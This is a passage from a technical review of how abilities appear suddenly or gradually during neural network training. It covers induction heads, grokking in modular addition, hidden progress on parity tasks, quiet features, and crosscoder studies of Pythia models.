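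When $K$ was large, the networks first learned to predict from how common each state was in the sequence, ignoring the order. The loss plateaued, then dropped sharply as the statistical induction head formed.

To explain the drop, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified transformer in which two numbers account for most of the change: $\delta$, how strongly the first layer favours the previous position, and $\beta$, how strongly the second layer favours positions whose record matches the current state. To a first approximation, increasing either alone changes nothing, and the benefit depends on their product. The plateau is therefore near a saddle point, as with a product of two small weights.

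A more careful calculation shows that each number does have a slight benefit of its own. In these random chains, a state is a little more likely than usual to recur two steps later, so attending to the previous state helps slightly even when $\beta$ is zero. Another weak correlation favours a positive $\beta$. On the plateau, this gives

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

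where $N$ is the sequence length, $H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the chains. Both parts grow steadily while the loss barely moves. The formula also predicts a wait proportional to $N/H_N$, so increasing the sequence length from 512 to 1,024 makes the wait about 1.8 times as long.

The final drop is sharp because attention depends exponentially on these numbers. Suppose there are 256 positions, only one of which is a match, and $\delta$ and $\beta$ rise together at a constant rate from 0 to 10.

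| Value of $\delta$ and $\beta$ | Previous-token head's attention to the preceding position | Induction head's attention to the match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 18% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 61% | 13% |
| 7 | 81% | 53% |
| 8 | 92% | 86% |
| 10 | 99% | 99% |

The relative width is 1.6 for the underlying numbers, about 0.8 for the previous-token head's attention, and about 0.3 for the induction head's attention. The induction head changes most abruptly because its score is $\beta$ times the previous-token head's attention, and that score then goes through another exponential. Composition makes the change sharper here, even though both parts grow at a constant rate.

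Gibson and colleagues tested their explanation by removing the correlation between states two steps apart. As predicted, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to time, while $\delta$ now grew with the square of time. The predicted effect of sequence length also held in the simplified model and in a two-layer transformer without its first block of neurons. The theory doesn't cover more sophisticated optimizers or other ways of encoding position, so it may not give the right timing for practical language models.

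Reddy (2023) proposed a related explanation in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*. A small network had to label an item using labelled examples from earlier in the sequence. Reddy traced the sharp transition in learning to a chain of nested nonlinear operations that the network learns one after another.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, instead intervened during training by clamping chosen activations, or holding them at set values, while the rest of the network learned. This revealed three interacting subcircuits behind the transition, which attend to the previous token, match the current token with an earlier one, and copy the answer. If the plateau exists because these parts depend on one another, supplying some of them ready-made should shorten it. Smeared keys,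 an architectural change, supply something close to the first part, and they made the transition happen earlier.

A more demanding task can produce several circuits in succession. In *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues trained networks to infer from examples which of several tasks to perform. The networks went through three phases, each with its own circuit. The first circuit ignored the examples, the second used part of the information in them, and the third used all of it. So a network whose accuracy jumps may already have had a working but less capable circuit.

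### Syntactic attention in BERT

Syntactic attention, which links grammatically related words, also forms abruptly. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studied BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words, and found that the loss dropped sharply as syntactic attention formed. Scores on grammar tests improved soon afterwards.

Chen and colleagues penalized the structure during training to test whether it caused the improvement. Networks penalized throughout training did worse on grammar, which suggests that the structure is necessary for that ability. But briefly suppressing it produced a better final model. They concluded that syntactic attention competes with other useful things the network could learn.

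This is evidence that the attention pattern matters, but it doesn't show that composition made the pattern appear suddenly. A head that links a verb to its subject might need information from earlier layers about which words are subjects and which are verbs. It might also rely partly on typical distances between words. The experiments don't separate the time the network took to develop the inputs to these heads from the time it took to learn the right pattern.

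### Circuits that form gradually

Having parts in several layers is not enough to make a circuit appear suddenly. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit in a small Pythia model that has such parts but did not appear all at once. One of the model's neurons responds to German text. In later layers, other neurons continue letter or word sequences common in German, but only if the German neuron is active.

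Both parts formed early, and each was useful by itself. The German neuron helped the model predict tokens that are common in German, while the later neurons made suitable completions more likely. The parts began to work together only afterwards, and this combined circuit formed gradually. Based on earlier work, Quirke and colleagues had expected a sudden transition. They also noticed that the model improved abruptly on many tasks around the time its learning rate finished warming up, which is another reason to be cautious about timing in the models of Olsson and colleagues.

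Gibson and colleagues found a second example in their Markov-chain networks. When $K$ was small, the networks memorized the training chains instead of forming an induction head. They first identified the chain from how common each state was, then gradually moved to a better method that used pairs of neighbouring states.

The circuit behind this better method is at least as elaborate as the induction circuit. The first attention layer retrieves the previous state, and a block of neurons encodes each pair of consecutive states. The second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, and another block of neurons uses the average to select the right transition probabilities. To confirm the role of the average, the researchers took the average from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted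 as if the sequence had come from the first chain.

Part of this circuit formed suddenly. The first layer's attention to the previous state rose sharply when the network began using pairs, as it did before the induction head formed. But the second attention layer continued to attend broadly, so it didn't have to find one particular set of positions. The network could also already predict reasonably well with its earlier method, and each pair it learned to use could improve those predictions. The gradual change in its predictions is therefore good evidence against a simple rule that more parts mean a sharper transition, but weaker evidence that all the parts develop smoothly.

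### Jumps in a single layer

The opposite test is to look for a jump where no attention head depends on another. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on a parity task. The input was 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits was the parity of three particular input bits, whose positions the network had to learn.

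The total loss had long plateaus separated by drops. Splitting it by output bit showed that the network was learning the outputs one at a time. In one example, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads that had attended almost evenly to all positions shifted their attention to the three that determined one output, and the loss on that output fell at the same time. The order and timing of the drops varied between random seeds.

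Parity is known to cause plateaus, but Baherwani and colleagues showed that finding the bits was the hard part and computing their parity was easy. When they added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions and let the rest of the network learn as before, the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

They also varied how many input bits each output depended on. The sparsest patterns were among the easiest to learn, although the title refers to sparse attention patterns. With 16 input bits, outputs that depended on about half of them were the hardest. With 32, the network made little progress within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all 32.

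The number of possible patterns helps explain this. There are 16 ways to choose one bit out of 16, 560 ways to choose three, 12,870 ways to choose eight, and only one way to choose all 16. An untrained head attends almost evenly to everything, which is already the right pattern if every bit matters. The count is only a rough guide to difficulty, because it ignores how much a partly correct pattern improves the prediction.

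### Longer contexts

The same researchers used cellular automata to study patterns that are simple to describe but have to be found in a long sequence. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that updates by a fixed rule, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Each training sequence used one of 256 rules, and the network had to work out which one from the earlier rows.

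With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As the rows got longer, the loss stayed flat for longer and then fell more abruptly, even though the pattern was still three neighbouring cells. With 512 cells per row, no network made progress in 10,000 steps. Because the number of tokens per batch was fixed, longer rows also meant fewer sequences in each batch, which could have made the training signal noisier.

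A bonus for attending to the right cells again removed the plateau, and the network began to improve after about 100 steps, whatever the length of the rows. This result is relevant to composition because the task needed more than one layer, and the experiment used four. With the bonus, the network no longer had to find the attention pattern, but it still had to combine information across layers.

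The complexity of the rule mattered much less. Changing the number of rules, or applying a rule several times between rows, generally didn't change the length of the plateau, although it could affect how long the network took to finish learning. This is evidence against the Bau Lab's suggestion that circuit complexity determines suddenness, at least if complexity means the amount of computation needed.

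A longer context can also help a network by providing more examples of a pattern. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports tests of context sizes from 4 to 2,048 tokens on natural text. Induction heads didn't form within a billion training tokens at sizes 4, 8 and 16, where passages rarely repeat a pair of tokens and so give an induction head little to copy. They also didn't form when only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair. However, in another comment published with the Olsson paper, Tom Lieberum reported that networks easily learned induction from artificial data with a context of only four tokens.

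Context length therefore has two opposing effects. A longer context is more likely to contain a useful repetition, but it also gives each head more positions to choose from. The first effect probably matters most for very short passages of natural text, while the second explains the results for cellular automata and the longer waits in Markov chains.

### Differences between training runs

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so their results can't show how much the timing varies by chance. Baherwani and colleagues examined Pythia models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. In one test, they gave a model a sequence followed by the same sequence without its last token, and the model had to supply the missing token. Every model with 160 million or 410 million parameters eventually succeeded. Some of the smaller models never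 did, and the rest learned at widely different times. Larger models learned earlier on average.

The probability of the correct answer, a continuous measure, stayed low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. After the first few hundred steps, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so the jump took at most 1,000 steps. A jump around step 50,000 would have a relative width of at most about 0.02, far smaller than the estimate for the window that Olsson and colleagues found. But the two measurements aren't directly comparable, because one follows the answer to a single question and the other averages over a large amount of text.

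To find out what had changed, the researchers took attention patterns from the checkpoint after a jump and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Using the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the circuit must already have been largely ready, since the earlier model could use the better patterns immediately. The researchers chose the 16 heads that raised the probability most, so the experiment shows that the patterns were enough to cause the jump, but not how many of them a network normally needs.

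Even within one model, different examples of the same copying task improved at different times. The heads responsible for different examples overlapped much more than they would by chance, but weren't identical. Averaging over many examples could therefore hide some of the jumps, as it does in the quantization model.

Gibson and colleagues found an even clearer split between seeds. With 94 chains in the training data, close to the boundary between memorizing and generalizing, some of their 64 networks formed an induction head early and others hadn't formed one after 50,000 steps. They explained this as a race between a memorization circuit and an induction circuit. Whichever predicts well first receives more of the training signal, which slows the other. Slowing the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the number of chains networks needed to generalize. Speeding up memorization,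 by giving the network the identity of each chain, raised that number about tenfold.

### Composition or the search for a pattern

The clearest comparisons are the experiments that separate the need to combine parts from the need to find a particular attention pattern.

| Case | Depends on several layers? | Must find a selective attention pattern? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | Yes | Yes | Transition |
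| Induction with smeared keys | No | Yes | Transition |
| Parity of three bits | No | Yes | Jumps |
| Parity with attention supplied | No | No | Smooth |
| Cellular automata with attention supplied | Yes | No | Almost no plateau |
| Memorizing Markov chains | Yes | Only in the first layer | Mostly gradual |

The difficulty of finding the right attention pattern predicts these results better than composition does. Composition still has an effect, because it can delay when a part becomes useful and because one attention layer can sharpen the changes in another. It matters less when the parts are already useful on their own, as in the German circuit.

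The evidence that isolates the search for an attention pattern comes mainly from tasks in which the relevant positions are fixed in advance. An induction head has to find different positions in every text, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that such patterns may behave differently. The Markov-chain results suggest that the same explanation partly applies to induction heads, but nobody has shown that it accounts for those in large language models. A more direct test would be to train a language model on ordinary text while supplying the correct attention pattern to one head at a time.

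## Is an algorithm learned suddenly, or does only the test score jump?

A network that learns modular addition can build up the algorithm over thousands of steps while its test score stays flat, and then the score rises much faster. The word "sudden" in the Bau Lab's third row therefore describes the score better than the algorithm. But the same task can also produce a sharp drop in loss when there is no memorization to hide the progress. Also, most of the measurements that reveal gradual growth require knowing how the finished network works.

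### The first report of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill the gaps in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. They gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In their most striking run, a network trained on half of the division table reached nearly perfect training accuracy in under 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000.

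The delay is very long, but the rise wasn't necessarily sudden. By these figures, the rise could have taken up to 900,000 steps, which looks short only on a logarithmic axis.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In another of their tasks, combining rearrangements of five objects, the training set was 25–30% of the table. Removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%, so five such cuts would make that time five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose roughly together.

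### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113 and worked out how it adds. The network turns each number into a position on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

1. The network represents an input $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, meaning how many times the position goes round the circle as $a$ runs from 0 to 113.
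2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values together, which gives the position of the sum:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos w(a+b-c)$. This is 1 for the correct answer and smaller for all the others.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the results.

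On a clock with seven hours, 5 + 4 gives 2. At frequency 1, each hour is a turn of about 51 degrees, so the cosine and sine are (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. Putting these into the two formulas gives (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2. The scores for the seven candidate answers are then as follows.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
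| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The correct answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency but by 1.60 with two, because the waves peak together only at the correct answer.

Additional frequencies are even more important with 113 numbers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel when added.

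Several tests supported this account. A weighted sum of the five waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Four networks with other random seeds used the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

### Restricted and excluded loss

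Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they could measure how much of the algorithm the network had learned at earlier points in training. They defined two progress measures, which both treat the network's output scores as a sum of waves.

Restricted loss is the loss after a researcher keeps only a constant and the waves that the algorithm uses. It falls as the addition circuit improves, even if other parts of the network still spoil the final answer.

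Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after the researcher deletes only the key frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so deleting a few should barely affect them. A rise in excluded loss therefore suggests that the network has begun to use the algorithm for sums it had memorized.

These measures divide the run into three phases. One epoch is one training step here, because every step used the whole training set.

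| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High and flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops | Continues to fall | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gradually switches from memorized answers to the algorithm, but neither the training loss nor the test loss shows it. The training loss stays low because both methods give the right answers on the training examples. The test loss stays high because the memorized material still adds noise to the scores for new sums. Suppose the algorithm adds 6 points to the right answer's score, while the leftover memorization adds 8 to a wrong answer's, so the network answers wrongly. If the leftover effect shrinks to 5 points, the network answers correctly, although the algorithm hasn't changed.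 In line with this, the network was more accurate during training when the researchers restricted it to the key frequencies.

The internal changes were more gradual than the drop in test loss, but the contrast is less extreme than "gradual" and "sudden" suggest. If the whole drop happened during the cleanup phase, its relative width is at most about 0.5. The internal changes weren't perfectly steady either, since the restricted loss curve bent when the test loss began to drop, and the weights became concentrated on a few frequencies mostly during cleanup.

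### Why is generalization delayed?

Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A circuit persists only if it lowers the loss enough to offset this shrinkage. If two circuits fit the training data equally well, weight decay pushes the network toward the one with smaller weights. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, while the addition algorithm requires weights of roughly the same size for any number of examples, so beyond some number of examples the algorithm has the smaller weights. The network still memorizes first because memorization is easier to learn.

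If this account is right, delayed generalization needs weight decay or something like it, and the amount of data matters. Experiments by Nanda and colleagues largely support this. Without any regularization, their networks never generalized and excluded loss didn't rise. Weaker weight decay lengthened the delay. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights couldn't. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the table hadn't generalized after 40,000 epochs.

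The size of the table had a similar effect. Modulo 53, 30% of the table is only about 840 sums, which the networks can easily memorize. They never generalized with the usual weight decay, but did at five times that strength. Modulo 401, 30% is about 48,000 sums, and the networks generalized immediately.

According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and colleagues (2023) used the difference in efficiency to predict two new effects, and then found both. One was "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to only partial test accuracy. The other was the loss of a grokked solution. These successful predictions support the explanation more strongly than fitting it to known results would.

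But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the division run in which test accuracy took nearly a million steps to catch up used none. Nanda and colleagues suggest that instabilities in the optimizer may have a similar effect in runs like this. Still, Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes to training.

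Kumar and colleagues proposed an alternative explanation of grokking in 2024, in which the network moves from lazy to rich learning. It fits the training examples in the lazy regime and generalizes only after entering the rich regime, where its features change. If they are right, grokking can happen without weight decay, larger initial weights should lengthen the delay before generalization, and a network that learns useful features from the start shouldn't grok.

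Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, also emphasize the size of the weights. Plotted against the overall size of the weights, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network with large weights can therefore have a low training loss and a high test loss, and its test loss falls only when its weights have shrunk towards the bottom of the U. Using this idea, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally occur, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Their result also fits the lazy-to-rich account, in which the initial size of the weights matters too. Training from large weights without weight decay would be a better test, because the explanation that weight decay favors circuits that need smaller weights doesn't explain why such a network would ever generalize.

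Grokking can also occur in models that have no features to learn. Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). They also induced it on algorithmic data by adding irrelevant dimensions to the input. They suggest it may be possible in any model whose fitting is guided by both error and complexity. A change of features can't explain the delay in linear regression, where the features are fixed, so delayed generalization probably has more than one cause.

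### Sharp drops without memorization

Removing memorized material can explain why test performance lags behind training performance, but it can't explain every sharp drop in loss. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on at least 60% of the table for addition modulo 113, training and test loss fell together, but still sharply.

Ordinary five-digit addition gave a similar result. The network trained on new random sums at every step, so it was very unlikely to see the same sum twice, yet the loss on individual digits of the answer dropped at different times. When the researchers limited the network to 700 sums, it memorized them and then grokked. They concluded that grokking occurs when a network learns a task that already produces a sharp transition, but with limited data and some pressure towards simpler solutions.

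Parity tasks show that progress can stay hidden even when a network has no memorized examples to clean up. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network to find the parity of a few relevant bits in a longer string, using new random strings at every step. In most cases, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly.

Three results count against the explanation that training searches at random until it happens to find the right bits. Some runs of a random search should succeed very early, but none did in a million trials of one set-up. The timing of success depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network saw. Making the network wider also eventually stopped helping, although more neurons should speed up a random search.

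Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient can identify the relevant bits from the first step. For example, suppose a single neuron whose weights all start at 1 is trained on the parity of two bits among five. If training rewards agreement between the neuron's output and the parity, the average first update raises the two relevant weights by 0.1875 times the learning rate and lowers the other three by 0.0625 times the learning rate. One neuron of this kind can't compute parity, but the update separates the relevant bits from the others. With more bits, the difference is much smaller and takes many updates to build up.

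To observe this in practice, they measured how far the weight that moved most had moved from its starting value. This distance increased during the plateau, and it increased differently when the network trained on random labels.

But hidden progress needn't be steady. Barak and colleagues also analysed a simplified network that multiplies several weighted sums together. For a parity of four bits, each relevant weight $v$ grows as $dv/dt = v^3$. Starting from 1, the weight takes three-quarters of the time until it would become infinite to reach 2, and it reaches 10 at 99% of that time. The weight grows throughout but accelerates sharply, so a jump in accuracy partly reflects a rapid change inside the network.

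The plateau isn't inherent in the task, either. Two of the wider networks, which raised each neuron's weighted sum to a power instead of applying the usual activation function, had no plateau. Their error fell roughly in a straight line from the start.

### Quiet features

Weight movements show that something in a network is changing, but not what it is. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked instead for recognizable steps of an algorithm. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, and never repeated an example, so memorization couldn't explain a plateau. In six of the tasks, the lowest loss they achieved barely improved over a wide range of compute and then dropped.

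They then trained linear probes to read intermediate values from the network's activations, such as the carry in addition or the queue of nodes still to visit in breadth-first search, which visits the nodes of a graph in order of their distance from a starting node. Probes could detect some of these values, which they called "quiet features", while the task loss was still flat or falling slowly. Other values, the "loud features", appeared only as the loss fell quickly.

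Most of these comparisons were between separate networks of the same size, trained with different amounts of compute, so they don't directly show one network changing. But the researchers also found quiet features within single training runs before the drop.

To test whether the networks use these values, Naidu and colleagues removed the direction each probe had found, changing the activations only as much as needed for the probe's output to favor no value over another. They compared the effect with that of removing a random direction.

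| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | −43.6 |

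This is good evidence that networks use the carry and the queue, though the results for the first number are much less consistent. Accuracy can fall by 93 points only in a network that already does the task well. These tests therefore show that the features matter to a successful network, but not what they do during the plateau or whether their early appearance causes the later drop.

The network may not end up using the quiet features. With larger computing budgets, many again became harder for the probes to detect. The extended version, *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), describes many as disappearing, although the probes still did better than on untrained networks. Naidu and colleagues suggest the networks may have learned other ways of representing the same information, but they didn't test this.

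### What happens inside a plateau

An earlier study of plateaus, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024), trained BERT to fill in missing entries in a table of numbers. At first, the network copied the marker for a missing entry. When the loss dropped, it began predicting the entries accurately, and its attention heads developed patterns that suited the task.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, followed such a change more closely. The main task was to copy the first number in a list and then add each neighbouring pair modulo 17, so the list 3, 16, 5 should produce 3, 2, 4. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on new examples at every step. They removed the exponential function from attention so that it couldn't have caused the abruptness.

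The network quickly learned to copy the first number, which requires no addition. For the rest of the answer, it tended to repeat the same number. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs matched the next one. Its internal activations at different positions also became nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means they point in exactly the same direction).

Meanwhile, the attention head was improving. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of its attention that went to the positions needed for each answer. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and was already rising between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly changed. Repetition also began to decline in that period.

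Researchers changed the network's attention during training to test whether it was holding back learning. When they multiplied attention to the correct positions by ten from the start, the network learned sooner and its activations became less alike. When they reduced that attention, the plateau lasted longer. Starting with the embeddings and attention pattern of a fully trained network removed the plateau, but starting with its trained neurons did not. Baherwani and colleagues' experiments on parity and cellular automata also suggest that finding an attention pattern is the slow part.

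Larger networks go through a similar early stage of repetition. In four Pythia models, the average similarity between activations rose from 0.4–0.65 at the start to above 0.9 within a few steps. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These results don't show that large models' later abilities appear after the same kind of hidden progress. Gopalani and Hu leave open why the right attention pattern takes so long to learn.

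### Does grokking happen in language-model pretraining?

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorize it through repetition, as networks did in the original experiments. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) nevertheless reports a form of grokking in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues examined ten equally spaced checkpoints and counted a training text as memorized once its loss fell and stayed low. They matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and science. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off, and the timing differed between groups. Li and colleagues call this "local grokking".

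This differs from grokking in the original sense, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A low loss on a text that the model has seen once, or not yet seen, may reflect what it learned from other texts. The way they grouped the questions is a bigger problem. They kept mainly questions that the model always answered correctly from some checkpoint on, and grouped them by that checkpoint. A group selected this way will show a rise in accuracy at about that time, even if accuracy on the whole benchmark improves gradually. The delay then depends on which texts they matched with which questions.

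They also looked for an internal change that accompanies the rise. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. After the loss on a set of texts had levelled off, different texts began to take more similar routes through the experts, and each text's route became more consistent from one layer to the next. Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations of 0.92 to 0.99.

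The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that change steadily over fewer than ten checkpoints will be strongly correlated. But the changes in routing show that the model kept reorganizing after its loss on those texts had settled.

### Could progress measures have given a warning?

It would be valuable to know in advance that a network was about to gain an ability. Most measures in the studies of hidden progress depend on information that a researcher wouldn't have at the time, although the studies are often taken to show that such prediction is possible.

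| Measure | What the researcher has to know |
|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | The frequencies used by the finished network |
| Share of attention on the correct positions | The attention pattern that solves the task |
| Probes for quiet features | The intermediate steps of a suitable algorithm |
| Largest change in any weight | The starting weights |
| Repetition and similarity of activations | Nothing about the solution |

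Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive a progress measure from a finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. This is a serious limitation for restricted and excluded loss, because different runs settle on different frequencies. To avoid it, Nanda and colleagues suggest calculating the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and taking the largest value, which they report gives broadly similar curves. The researcher then doesn't need to know which frequencies the network will use, but still needs to know that it will use frequencies.

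Even a measure that moves early may not predict when the jump will come. The five networks trained with different seeds all finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but they reached the later phases at different times. So a rise in excluded loss could have shown that an algorithm was forming, but not how long it would take. Nanda and colleagues say they have no way to predict the timing.

The simpler measures can be hard to interpret. A large change in one weight suggests that a network learning parity is making progress, but a language model's weights change for many reasons at once. Repetition declines as the small transformers begin to learn, but in OLMo-2 the similarity of activations had already fallen sharply by step 600, long before the end of training. Li and colleagues calculated their correlations only from checkpoints after benchmark accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so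 their results don't show whether routing changes first.

According to Li and colleagues, Notsawo and colleagues (2023) found that early oscillations in the training loss could indicate whether a network would grok later. This is the most direct attempt at prediction that Li and colleagues cite, and it doesn't depend on understanding the algorithm.

To test a progress measure properly, researchers would have to fix the measure and a threshold using one set of runs, then apply both to new runs during training. The new runs would have to include networks that never generalize, so that false alarms could be counted. Modular addition would be a good place to start, because each run takes little compute and small changes in the amount of data determine whether the network generalizes.

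## Do the same patterns hold in large language models and other architectures?

Language models with billions of weights develop some features abruptly and others gradually within the same training run. Recurrent networks also have plateaus followed by sharp drops in loss, but the cause can differ from the one in transformers. Many of the more specific findings come from only one kind of network.

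### Following features through pre-training

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features for many checkpoints, so researchers don't need to fit a new probe at each one. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to follow tens of thousands of features in Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

The crosscoder takes the activations that every checkpoint produces for the same token $x$ and converts them into a list of feature activations $f_i(x)$, most of which are zero. The list is the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint $\theta$ has its own vectors for turning it back into activations:

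$$a_\theta(x) \approx b_\theta + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_{i,\theta}$$

Here $a_\theta(x)$ denotes the checkpoint's activations, $b_\theta$ is a constant, and $d_{i,\theta}$ is the vector for feature $i$. The crosscoder is trained to minimize reconstruction error plus a penalty on each active feature proportional to the length of its vectors. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the penalty shrinks its vector there to almost zero. The vector's length therefore measures how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. For example, a feature for plural nouns might have a length of 0 at step 512, 0.4 at step 1,000 and 1 at step 10,000.

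Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000, and examined the middle layer of each model. Most features followed one of two patterns.

- Initialization features are present in the untrained network, where they respond to specific tokens. They drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then gradually decay.
- Emergent features mostly begin to form around step 1,000 and reach their peak at various later times. Some appear only late in training.

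Some emergent features reached their peak soon after they appeared, while others took much longer. This is direct evidence that a language model can learn features both suddenly and gradually, but it is less clear how sudden the fastest changes were. The late checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, so a feature that appears between two of them around step 100,000 has a relative width of at most about 0.14. Measuring the time to the peak can also make a sudden change look gradual if a feature jumps to most of its final strength and then strengthens slowly.

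The penalty may also sharpen some of the curves. Suppose a feature's true strength rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the penalty subtracts 0.3 and sets any strength below 0.3 to zero. The measured strength then has a relative width of about 0.86 instead of 1.6. Ge and colleagues checked the vector lengths against linear probes and concluded that the lengths measure a feature's strength reasonably well, which makes a large distortion less likely.

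They also found that around step 1,000, most features changed to a direction nearly perpendicular to their earlier one. The neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the change could have taken a hundred steps or a thousand. After that, the features rotated more slowly. Most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later, so a typical feature that appeared at step 1,000 must have persisted through nearly all of them.

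### Complexity and induction features

To test whether complex features emerge later, Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 emergent features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex), using the texts that activated each one most strongly. The correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.31, so complex features tended to peak later, but complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. This result doesn't support the Bau Lab's suggestion that complexity determines suddenness, because it concerns when features peak, not how quickly they form.

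In Pythia-6.9B, simple rules identified 230 previous-token features, which depend on the token before the current one, and 827 induction features. An induction feature activates when a token recurs, and it helps predict the token that followed the earlier occurrence. The previous-token features appeared at around training steps 1,000 to 5,000, while most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because an induction head normally relies on a previous-token head.

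But most of the induction features appeared between 21 and 210 billion tokens into training, much later than the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in which Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning developed. Each Pythia step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the earlier window would correspond to roughly steps 1,200 to 2,400.

The two studies probably measured different things. An induction head can copy any repeated token, and a model needs only a few such heads to improve at in-context learning. If one layer has 827 induction features, each probably covers only some kinds of repetition. The general ability could then appear early and quickly, while the model keeps adding more specialized features for a long time. The Pythia experiments by Baherwani and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, because different examples of one copying task improved at different times.

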